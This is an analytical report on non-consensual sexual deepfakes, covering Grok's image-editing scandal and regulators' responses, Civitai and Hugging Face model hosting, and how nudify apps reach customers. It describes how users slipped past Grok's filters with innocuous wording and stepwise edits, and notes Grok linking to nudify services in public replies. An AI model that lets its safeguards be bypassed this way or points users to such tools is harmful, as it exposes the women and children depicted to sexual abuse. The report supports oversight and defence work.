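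On 14 January, xAI extended the block to the chatbot inside X and to the standalone app, including for paying users. X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but applied some of the new restrictions only in places where such images are illegal. Those location-based restrictions may not protect a woman whose country has stricter laws than the user's. They may also miss many of Grok's pictures, which showed people in bikinis, because laws written for nudity may not cover them. In spring 2026, Canadian MPs amended a bill to criminalise "nearly nude" deepfakes as well, but voted down wording that would have covered other sexualised or humiliating scenes.

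Late in January, X and the standalone Grok app still let journalists digitally undress people. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users stated that the subjects had not consented. In March, xAI limited the standalone app's image tab to paying users. In June, reporters again found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's own site. These reports show that misuse was still possible, but they can't show how common it was.

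X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not give the starting number. xAI gave no figures for the standalone app. The commissioner concluded in June that the companies had added real safeguards but had not shown that they worked.

### Failures of the model, the product and the platform

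A company that runs an image generator can check the user's request, the photograph the user uploads, the finished picture and the user's account. xAI says it was already filtering requests and outputs before December and comparing files with lists of known CSAM. Stopping newly generated abusive pictures depended almost entirely on the filters.

A check on the request uses little computation because it can block the request before the model runs. But some of xAI's filters looked for particular words, and users got past them with innocent-sounding ones. xAI has since begun testing a system that evaluates requests in context. Requests are harder to check when users edit by conversation, because a user can reach a forbidden picture through a series of small changes that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a service's refusals over whole sequences of edits instead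 of one prompt at a time.

The company can check whether an uploaded photograph appears to show a real person or a child. This matters because a request for swimwear means something different for a picture of a schoolgirl than for a fashion sketch. After the scandal, xAI said it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing.

Checking the finished image should be the most robust of these controls, because disguising the wording of a request doesn't hide what the image shows. xAI had such a filter, but the images still got through. One possible reason is that its rules prohibited showing people "in a pornographic manner", and a filter built to that standard could allow an image of a classmate in a bikini.

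Account limits deter people who can be identified, and they let a company suspend repeat offenders or report them to the police, but suspending accounts one at a time is too slow when large numbers of people misuse a tool. xAI relied heavily on account limits in its privacy assessment. It capped requests from logged-out users, reasoning that this would tie abuse to accounts it could ban, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The commissioner objected that xAI had planned for a few bad actors and had not considered that large numbers of ordinary users might do the same.

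OpenAI's safeguards on DALL-E 2 show that a closed service could be more restrained than Grok, but DALL-E 2 also had fewer editing features and no social network attached, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its filters. Wu and colleagues caution that nobody can rank today's image services by safety without a shared test. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that it left out industry-standard safeguards. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points to a reported staff shortage, with internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

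The product's design also caused a problem that better filters would have reduced but not removed. @Grok let a user alter a stranger's photograph and published the result in a thread where the stranger and her followers could see it. xAI had assessed the privacy risks of Grok in general but not of @Grok, arguing that the account only combined two existing services, generating a picture and posting it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed, because an automatic public post affects the person in the picture in a way that a private result does not. Without retraining the model, X and xAI could have limited editing to pictures that users had uploaded themselves, let people exclude their own posts, or kept results private until someone chose to publish them.

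As a content platform, X had an advantage that other social networks lack. Every @Grok reply came from one known account, so X could find those pictures without working out which images were synthetic. The companies say they began sweeping for violations on 28 December. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on 15 January, and that some pictures stayed accessible at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts. The 29% comes to about 30 pictures, which is too few to give a precise rate, but leaving them available was a serious failure because such material is illegal in all circumstances.

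X's figures for Canada show that a platform learns little if it waits for complaints. X has about 8.8 million daily users in the country, and by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from Canadian users. xAI could not produce an equivalent figure for its standalone app because it had no reliable way of counting.

### Which role each regulator pursued

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, treated X as a content platform. It wrote to the company on 5 January and opened a case under the Online Safety Act a week later. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

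Ofcom could act against X only because the pictures had spread there, and the Act did not give it the same power over the model. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app. The Act covers a chatbot's pictures if users can share them with one another on the service, if they come from an internet search, or if they are pornographic, in which case the main duty is to keep children out. A man who privately made an intimate image of a coworker in the app would therefore fall outside Ofcom's case, although from 6 February he would himself be committing a crime.

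According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts to test X and its built-in Grok in February and March. Ofcom narrowed its case on 14 October. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age checks, and X had fixed the problem, which Ofcom did not directly connect with the Grok reports. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) leaves the case open on illegal content. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year and has not issued a provisional finding.

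The European Commission also approached X as a platform, under the EU's Digital Services Act, but its investigation also covers the decision to add Grok. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (26 January 2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before deploying them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* reports an official's statement that the January fixes had not removed the Commission's wider concerns.

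The Commission had still not decided the case in early December. Vergnolle reports that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that it rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one of them. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had no right to leave it out. If the Commission accepts the omission, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a generator by assigning it to a sister company. She also asks whether the EU needed the ban on AI undressing tools that took effect that week, or only needed to enforce its existing rules.

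Data protection law avoids this problem because it covers anyone who processes personal data, whether to train a model, edit a photograph or publish the result. The UK's Information Commissioner opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February, covering how they developed and deployed Grok. In the same month, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an investigation that examines, among other things, whether X built in data protection from the start and assessed the risks beforehand.

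Canada's case got furthest. X and xAI argued that users decide what to create, so they bear the main responsibility, and that people use the tool for personal and artistic purposes. The commissioner answered that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, and were accountable for how it used people's photographs. They needed the express consent of anyone shown in a sexualised deepfake and had no process to obtain it. The commissioner accepted that checking consent might be impractical on a general-purpose service, but concluded that a company unable to check must prevent such images effectively. Samra, a lawyer who advises on such cases, reads the decision as a sign that AI developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse of their products.

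The decision has limited force. The commissioner's office can neither fine a company nor compel it to change its policies, according to The American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026). The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could demonstrate adequate safeguards. They refused, but agreed to outside audits, regular monitoring and quarterly reports. The office recorded the complaint as well founded and unresolved.

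Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X announced more safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February. The Philippines blocked it for less than a week. The bans gave the group an immediate reason to act without governments having to decide which company was responsible, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok harmlessly. xAI's wider block of 14 January followed the first two bans and the opening of Ofcom's case. No regulator had yet issued a ruling, so the pressure behind the main fixes was as much political and commercial as legal.

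Prosecutors and police also took up the case. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a wider criminal investigation, and in April Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, ignored a summons to a hearing. Irish police had 244 open investigations by early March, about half of them into CSAM. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the first to sue xAI over images of themselves.

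### The company's answer and the argument about free speech

X and xAI say CSAM and NCII have no place on their services and that they take all reasonable steps to prevent them. They blame "adversarial users" who deliberately got around the safeguards, and say they suspended repeat offenders and reported some to the police. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Even if true, his statement does not address the complaint about children in sexual poses or transparent clothing. X's revised privacy assessment presented the December incident as evidence that its response procedure was effective. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected that claim because the main technical fixes had taken more than ten days.

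Both the users who typed the requests and the companies are responsible, because Grok made each picture on xAI's computers and, in the public replies, posted it automatically. A platform that receives a finished file from a stranger can more plausibly argue that it only carried the file.

In January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that all options were open, including a ban on X. Musk then accused his government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", and Anna Paulina Luna, a US member of Congress, called for sanctions against the UK if it banned X. Ofcom says it "is not a censor", because it judges a company's precautions and does not order the removal of particular posts, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*.

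The objection is strongest against blocking all of X, which would silence millions of people because of one feature. Ofcom says a court order to block a service faces a high bar because of its effect on freedom of expression. Having Grok refuse to undress people in photographs restricts expression much less, since users can still criticise or caricature them in other ways. It does restrict adults who want to make sexual images of themselves, which xAI's terms did not clearly forbid. A specialised service could verify the identity and agreement of everyone shown before generating anything, as the Canadian commissioner already expects pornography sites to do before they publish users' material.

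## Civitai and Hugging Face: what happens when a model host does or does not moderate

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can control it the way xAI controls Grok. The model host comes closest, because it decides which altered versions strangers can find and download. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. Hugging Face already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but relied heavily on users to report it.

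### Adapters of real people, made to order

Civitai launched in late 2022 as a site for sharing altered versions of Stable Diffusion and similar models. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), it showed large sample pictures made with each model, and users could rate, like and comment on models, much as on a social network. By November 2024 it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month.

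Many files on Civitai are adapters, and 20 photographs may be enough to train one that reproduces a particular person's likeness. Users combine the adapter with an image model, which largely determines whether the pictures can be sexual. Before the ban, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022.

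People who could not make an adapter could pay for one by posting a bounty. They described the file or picture they wanted, attached examples and offered a reward in the site's virtual currency, and other users competed to deliver it. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 public bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About three in five asked for an adapter. The researchers used a language model to find requests for depictions of real people, then checked its selections by hand and confirmed 323, or 6.7% of all the bounties. Of these, 289 targeted women, and the most common targets were actors and actresses.

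Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit, but that number understates the risk because an adapter ordered with harmless example pictures can make sexual ones later. The count may also be too low. The language model would not process the most explicit images, so for bounties with such images the researchers gave it only the title and description, and it could have missed a person who appeared only in the pictures.

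Civitai's early controls worked poorly. It put a notice on many bounties (user requests) for real people, allowing only work-safe, non-commercial images and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-explicit bounties but only 58% (14 of 24) of the explicit ones. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found both explicit and non-explicit examples on the site afterwards. They did not compare the numbers before and after the ban, so it may still have reduced the number of bounties.

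The bounties also show how little a host can learn about consent. Three requesters said they wanted pictures of themselves. After other users objected, another requester said they were married to the woman in the example pictures. The site had no procedure for her to confirm that she had agreed.

### The ban of May 2025

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness, extending a ban that had covered only bounties. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new AI rules in the US and Europe. 404 Media had already reported repeatedly on abuse on Civitai. The payment companies did not see the models directly, but Civitai needed them to process its customers' payments.

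Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the ban. They had been studying the site for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), which draws on more than 230,000 models and 40 million images.

A ban on likenesses is easier to enforce than a ban on non-consensual sexual images. A model's name usually identifies the person it depicts, so the host does not have to guess what a downloader will do with it. But the ban also removes models with legitimate uses. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. Adults also lose a place to share adapters of their own faces.

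### Where the deleted models went

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed their models, and users copied the models during that time. They had begun organising on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when Civitai first said that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. By July, volunteers had moved models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

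The copies were hard to recognise on Hugging Face because uploaders had given them generic names, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. People instead used a separate website that matched each deleted Civitai listing to its copy. The reporter found the copies the same way, starting from Wagner and Cetinić's list of deleted models, which included each file's digital fingerprint.

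Hugging Face could have used those fingerprints for hash matching if Civitai or the researchers had shared the list. An uploader can defeat an exact match by changing the file slightly, but the check would have caught unaltered copies without anyone having to judge what each model was for. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026), a study of eight model hosts, recommends that hosts share such fingerprints and tell one another when they remove a model.

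The models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report, according to *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* in Transformer, a publication about AI. Transformer also found a model for making sexual images of an actress with a teenage appearance. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban, so Hugging Face already had a moderation problem before it received the models Civitai deleted.

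After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of web addresses, the company removed some of the models but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress made at 15. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Its head of communications said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself.

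Copies were still on Hugging Face a year later. In data running to May 2026, Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to 942 repositories, the folders in which users store their models. Four in five of those repositories had no description or an empty one, which gives users who come across them little reason to report them. But a third of the repositories held more than 100 files each, and all 3,820 files had been uploaded by just 424 accounts, which a company of Hugging Face's size could review by hand.

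### Did the ban reduce abuse?

404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily", and the early numbers are consistent with that. The 5,000 models it found on Hugging Face were about a tenth of the 50,000 Civitai had deleted, though more copies may have been on private drives or on hosts that nobody checked. The copies had also lost the search listings, ratings and sample pictures that had brought them to millions of visitors' attention.

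The ban changed much less for people already committed to making such images. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where users ask one another for sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, they found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as explicit. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original host at least once. This figure doesn't show what share of removed models survive, because the study counted only working links and so missed models that had vanished for good.

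The same caution applies to the 997 models that Wang and colleagues found in an archive after Civitai removed them. Their study covers models for any content that at least one major host prohibits or restricts, including sexual poses and copyrighted cartoon characters. Only 935 of the 23,947 models in the collection were made to depict real people, so the 997 are mostly evidence of how well deleted models survive in general.

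Wang and colleagues also describe a sudden migration of models from Civitai to the archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules. The archive copies listings from other hosts, so a single bulk import could have caused the spike without thousands of developers deciding to move. New Civitai uploads of the kinds of model they studied fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May. These figures concern the April rules and cannot show the effect of the ban on content depicting real people, which came later in May.

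Download counts don't show whether the ban reduced misuse either. The archive lists an average of about 23,000 downloads per model, compared with 1,500 on Civitai, but it may have copied some counts from the original hosts or preserved the most popular models first. Nobody has measured how many sexual images of real people users made before and after the ban, or how many users gave up trying to make them.

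Newer tools also limit what a ban on models of named people can achieve. Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual images and videos on the 4chan board and estimated that 56% depicted people who were not celebrities. An earlier study put the share at under 5%, but it examined a site that allowed only celebrity targets, so the comparison exaggerates the change. A man can now make such images by giving an editing model a photograph of a coworker, without an adapter trained on her, and hosts offer these general-purpose models under names that don't identify any victim.

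### Hugging Face Spaces: the audit of July 2026

Hugging Face is a much broader service than Civitai. In July 2026 it held more than 2.9 million models and nearly a million datasets, which universities, companies and individual researchers use for all kinds of AI work. It also had 1.5 million Spaces. A Space is a demonstration that lets a visitor run a model in a web browser, usually for free and without installing anything. Its author writes the code, and Hugging Face hosts it.

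AI Forensics, the nonprofit that had sampled Grok's pictures, examined these Spaces in three ways, which Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) describe in *Unmoderated by Design*.

Researchers began with the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces in 14 categories and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video, nearly 500 in all. Only 3% contained a check on the finished image, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. This method can miss safeguards outside the Space's own code, such as a filter at an external service the Space calls, or a model that has not learned to produce nudity.

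The researchers therefore also ran the test in which seven of nine leading image editors undressed an artificial woman. They gave every model the same plain request, so the result reflects what an ordinary visitor could do. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for all image editors on the site, but Hugging Face's own ranking directed visitors to these nine.

AI Forensics then published its own image-editing Spaces to see what people wanted from such tools. The Spaces recorded what users submitted and returned an error message without generating anything. In a week, they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A vision-language model sorted these, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand.

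| What users asked for | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Sexual content involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were 95% of the people users wanted to undress or sexualise. Recognisable public figures made up less than 4% of the requests. The researchers could not determine whether some of the other pictures showed AI-generated people.

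Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but there are reasons to doubt this. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each attempt counts as another submission. People refused by mainstream services may also be especially likely to try an unfamiliar tool. The group collected no account details or internet addresses, which protected users' privacy but makes it impossible to tell how many people sent the requests. The experiment does show that an ordinary-looking image editor can receive hundreds of sexual requests within a week.

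In a technical note from August, AI Forensics gave a different figure for requests depicting children. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) puts them at "up to 4.5%". Most of the difference arises because the two percentages are shares of different totals. The earlier 6.7% is a share of sexual requests only and works out at about 53 submissions, or 4.9% of all 1,081. The 4.5% is a share of all submissions, or about 49. Neither document explains the remaining difference of about four submissions, which could be the result of rechecking the labels.

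### A test for undressing tools

The August note answers critics who said that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because they run arbitrary code. In its method, an automated system uses each Space as a user would, submitting a picture of a clothed person and asking for an undressed version. One program checks whether the new picture is sexual, and another compares the faces in the two pictures. If the new picture is sexual and the face is the same, the Space can undress a person the user chooses.

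The face comparison distinguishes this test from a nudity filter. A tool that generates erotic pictures of invented people would pass, because there is no real face to preserve. The test cannot establish consent, so it would also flag a tool that adults use on their own photographs.

Bouchaud and Faddoul acknowledge several ways it can fail. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as the same person, and any threshold is arbitrary. Standard nudity detectors miss abuse in which the woman stays dressed, such as sexual poses or added bodily fluids. The comparison also fails if a user names a celebrity without uploading a picture, although such cases were rare in the group's sample.

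Researchers ran a prototype of the test on Hugging Face and found multiple Spaces that could undress people in images. They published no error rates, so the share of harmful Spaces the test misses and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags are unknown. Hugging Face would need both figures before it could remove Spaces automatically. The test could be useful for choosing which Spaces a person should review, even with a fairly high rate of false alarms.

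The test would also be practical for most of the popular tools, because 83% of the 55 image-editing Spaces that were trending on Hugging Face used the same software framework, which lets another program operate them automatically. A Space's author could change the code after passing the test, so the host would have to repeat it.

### Storing, listing and running a model

"Hosting" covers three activities that give a company very different amounts of knowledge and control.

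| Activity | What the host can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a file | The uploader, file name, fingerprint and any description | Delete the file, block identical copies, suspend the account |
| Listing it in search | Also the sample pictures, tags, ratings and popularity | Refuse to list it, label it, rank it lower |
| Running it on the host's computers | Potentially also the requests, uploaded photographs and results | Test the tool, require filters, stop running it |

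Hugging Face's hosting of renamed copies of Civitai's models was close to pure storage. The files had meaningless names and often no descriptions, and people learned what they were from another website. A host in that position cannot reasonably know what every file does. Hugging Face had less excuse for not knowing once journalists had sent it the files' addresses, and a list of fingerprints would have let it identify thousands of others.

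A host that lists a model knows more about its intended use, because the listing has to describe it. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify models on the eight hosts from their public listings alone, and it placed 1,105 of them in a category for minors in sexual contexts. It made some mistakes, and the category does not separate drawings from realistic pictures, but any of the hosts could have run the same check and sent the results to a moderator.

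Simple keyword searches are much less reliable. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven words that often appear in the names of abusive models and got more than 29,000 results. The words included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models. Searches also miss some models because some developers disguise sexual words with symbols or numbers.

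A host can also promote misuse without storing any model. Bouchaud and Semenzin found user-written pages on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face. Some pages promoting such services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though the magazine could not confirm that its questions were the reason.

A host has the most control when it runs the model, because a visitor to a Space cannot switch off a filter on Hugging Face's computers. The host can also refuse to provide computing power to an image editor that undresses people while leaving the model available to download. The Space's author shares this responsibility and can see the requests directly, as the AI Forensics experiment demonstrated. That author is effectively an app builder who uses Hugging Face's hosting and computing power.

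One company may store a model that another runs. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their collection on two commercial services that run models for paying developers. Most of these came from Civitai. The two services choose which models to offer and can check every request and picture, so they have less excuse than a site that only stores files for not knowing what their customers make.

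Leaving safeguards to uploaders has not worked well. Of the 1,141 complete models that Wang and colleagues collected, only 45 came with the standard safety filter for Stable Diffusion and its relatives, and eight of those included instructions for switching it off. The few Spaces that checked their output mostly used the same filter. It is free and already part of a common software library, so cost does not explain why so few uploaders include it.

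### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions before the magazine first published its article on the audit, on 28 July 2026. It later acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering requests or scanning results across the whole platform was not technically possible. But Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face "can easily filter what is coming in and coming out".

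Both statements go too far. Spaces run many kinds of code, and some may send their work to outside services, so a single filter would be hard to apply to all of them. But Hugging Face can find out whether a popular image editor undresses people by testing it from outside, as AI Forensics did, without inspecting every request. It can also require a filter before it lists an image editor or runs it for free.

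Two days after the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. In the letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published, she asked how the company reviewed Spaces before they became public, how many it had since found could make NCII, and how many it had removed. She also asked what prevented platform-wide filtering, which company in the chain was responsible for what, and how a victim could report a tool. Hassan requested answers by 20 August, but the letter did not itself impose any duty on the company.

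Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service that receives reports of illegal online content. By then, the EU was close to banning apps that undress people. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that such tools do not have to be apps. None of the nine editors that AI Forensics tested was presented as an undressing service.

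Hugging Face continued to remove models one at a time. In November 2026, after Nvidia bought the company, Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones remained. Those models are unrelated to synthetic media, but the response resembles the one Transformer described 16 months earlier.

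### The case for open repositories

The main argument against stricter moderation is that a public repository serves far more people than those who misuse it, including researchers who study harmful models to develop defences. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used the models in their collection. They judged only 15 to be designed for harmful services, while 48 were for research or testing. Many of the models concerned cartoon characters or general adult content, so the figures are weak evidence about adapters of real people, but they do show that a model with an alarming description can have ordinary uses.

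Reviewing every model before publication would also be expensive, since Hugging Face hosts millions of them, and a long wait would burden a student more than a large company. A cautious host might remove all AI-generated erotica to avoid judging consent, though Bouchaud and Semenzin themselves do not object to such erotica as such. Users may also leave a large host with strict rules for smaller ones that publish no rules and accept no complaints.

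These arguments are most persuasive for storing models. They are weaker for listing models in search, and weaker still for running a Space that undresses strangers in photos on Hugging Face's own computers, because a researcher can study the model without the company offering the service to everyone. Cui and colleagues conclude that hosts should concentrate on keeping harmful models from being published, since deletion rarely removes every copy. A host could do some of this without reviewing every upload. It could store a new image editor straight away, but test it before listing it in search or running it for the public.

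## Nudify apps: app stores, advertising, search, hosting and payment

A nudify app, which may be a website, a phone app or a bot on a messaging service, turns an ordinary photograph of someone, such as a coworker, into a fake nude. The user does not have to find a model or visit a model host. Since many operators sell nothing else, prevention depends mostly on the companies that bring them customers, keep them online and process their payments.

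### Credits, subscriptions and commissions

Operators typically take a general-purpose open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux and offer it through a website, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). New users get one to five pictures free. They then pay about 10 to 50 cents a picture in credits, or $10 to $20 a month for a subscription.

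Operators also pay affiliates to find customers. Each affiliate posts a personal link and earns a share of what people who follow it spend. One large service offers up to 40% and claims to have paid out $2.6 million, which would mean affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, could not verify the claim.

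In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 nudify websites through search engines and links on social media. Of the 163 that people in the UK could reach, only two verified that users were adults. The sites drew an estimated 40 million visitors a month, but this figure counts a person once for each site they visit and includes harmless users of the face-swap and photo-editing sites on the list.

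There are fewer operators than websites. Researchers examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared an icon file, a sign of common ownership. A privacy service hid the owner's registration details for 144 of the 181 sites. One of the busiest sites has company registrations in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law. It uses one company to collect money and another to provide the service. Anyone who wants to sue must first work out which company to name and in which country to file.

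### Where the customers come from

The institute also used data from the analytics company SimilarWeb to estimate how people reached the ten busiest sites, which received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

| Route | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
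| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

YouTube sent 1.8 million of the social media visits and X sent 1.3 million. The table probably understates the influence of social media and advertising. If someone clicks an advertisement for an app and later returns by typing its address, only the first visit counts as advertising and the rest count as direct.

Search brought nudify apps seven times as many visits as social media did. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to the apps on the first page for obvious search terms. Many top results were articles recommending particular apps, some on unrelated websites, including one about crochet. Patane found that affiliates had also planted advertisements as PDFs on dozens of university and government websites, very likely because search engines rank those domains highly. A search engine that removes an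 app's own site therefore still has to deal with the pages that promote it.

YouTube and X both prohibit links to harmful sites, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found YouTube videos offering discount codes for nudify apps. On X, Patane counted about 45,000 accounts, very likely automated or fake, that promoted one service more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026. Their posts followed 16 templates, which should have made them easy to detect.

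Chatbots are a newer route to nudify apps. Six leading chatbots, including Grok, refused when the institute asked for a list of these apps. But Patane saw Grok name and link to such services in public replies on X after users asked which app had made a picture.

### Meta and the advertisers who came back

Meta prohibits advertisements for nudify apps. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline HK, a Hong Kong company it accused of repeatedly getting around its checks. Meta alleged that the company had placed more than 87,000 advertisements through at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, according to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 ‘Nudify’ App Ads*. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Meta would also give other technology companies information about the advertisements and accounts it removed.

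Similar advertisements kept appearing. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, counted at least 9,156 on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, and more than 25,000 over the whole year. In January 2026, Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* identified at least 4,431 that had run since 4 December. Some of these seemed to be scams that led to services that couldn't make the promised pictures.

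Traffic did not fall either. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, before Meta sued. That total does not show what happened to Joy Timeline's own apps. It is also far below the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure for its ten busiest sites, equivalent to about 54 million visits a month. The two organisations probably disagree about which sites belong to the market, as it is unlikely to have grown fivefold over the winter.

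Advertisers adapted to Meta's checks. Between August 2025 and March 2026, Patane found four networks of Facebook pages that advertised nudify services. The pages had mostly replaced explicit wording with promises of "spicy" or "naughty" videos beside blurred pictures of women. Their links often led to harmless-looking domains that redirected visitors, and some of those domains evaded automated checks. A platform that examines only the advertisement and the first page will miss such services, so it has to follow the link as a customer would and check again after approving the advertisement.

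Better enforcement by Meta would directly reduce visits to the largest nudify sites only slightly. Facebook, Instagram and display advertising of all kinds together accounted for about 3% of visits to the ten busiest sites. The greater benefit may be that fewer people, especially teenagers, come across a nudify app without looking for one.

### App stores can remove a label or test what an app does

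Apple and Google review every app before they list it, and take up to 30% of what users spend inside it. Both prohibit apps that make sexualised images. For its January 2026 report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project tested dozens of apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. It asked image and video generators to undress the woman, and face-swap apps to put her face on a nude body. It used only free features, and where an app had none, it looked at the templates the app advertised.

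The researchers found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a woman nude or in minimal clothing. 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps in total. Together they had more than 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. Those figures include harmless uses of the apps, so they do not measure abuse. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* reports that Apple had rated some of the apps as suitable for ages four and up.

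After the researchers sent their list, Apple removed 27 apps, by the group's count, and Google removed 31. Each company removed more than half of the listed apps in its store. Apple had previously removed individual apps after media investigations, according to the Tech Transparency Project.

Apple's and Google's app stores were still helping people find nudify apps in April. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026), a summary of the group's second investigation, reports that searches for obvious terms turned up 46 apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's, and that about 40% of them could undress women in images. Both stores ran advertisements for nudify apps, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more. Apple then removed another 15 apps and contacted the developers of six, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026).

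By June, neither store returned any nudify apps when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue repeated searches that had found many in March. Nobody has shown how many users stopped and how many moved to websites. The published download counts are lifetime totals, which cannot fall when a store removes an app.

Removing apps marketed as nudifiers leaves many others that can do the same thing. According to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*, Eric Zeng of Georgetown University and his colleagues tested 155 face-swap apps by hand and found that 109 could make non-consensual sexual images. Another 16 blocked some attempts, so at most 30 blocked them consistently. Many of these apps are marketed as a way to make jokes for friends, so searching their descriptions for sexual words would miss them. Apple and Google could find them by testing apps with an artificial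 photograph during their existing app reviews.

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, it asked whether the services had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps, and how they make sure that their measures work.

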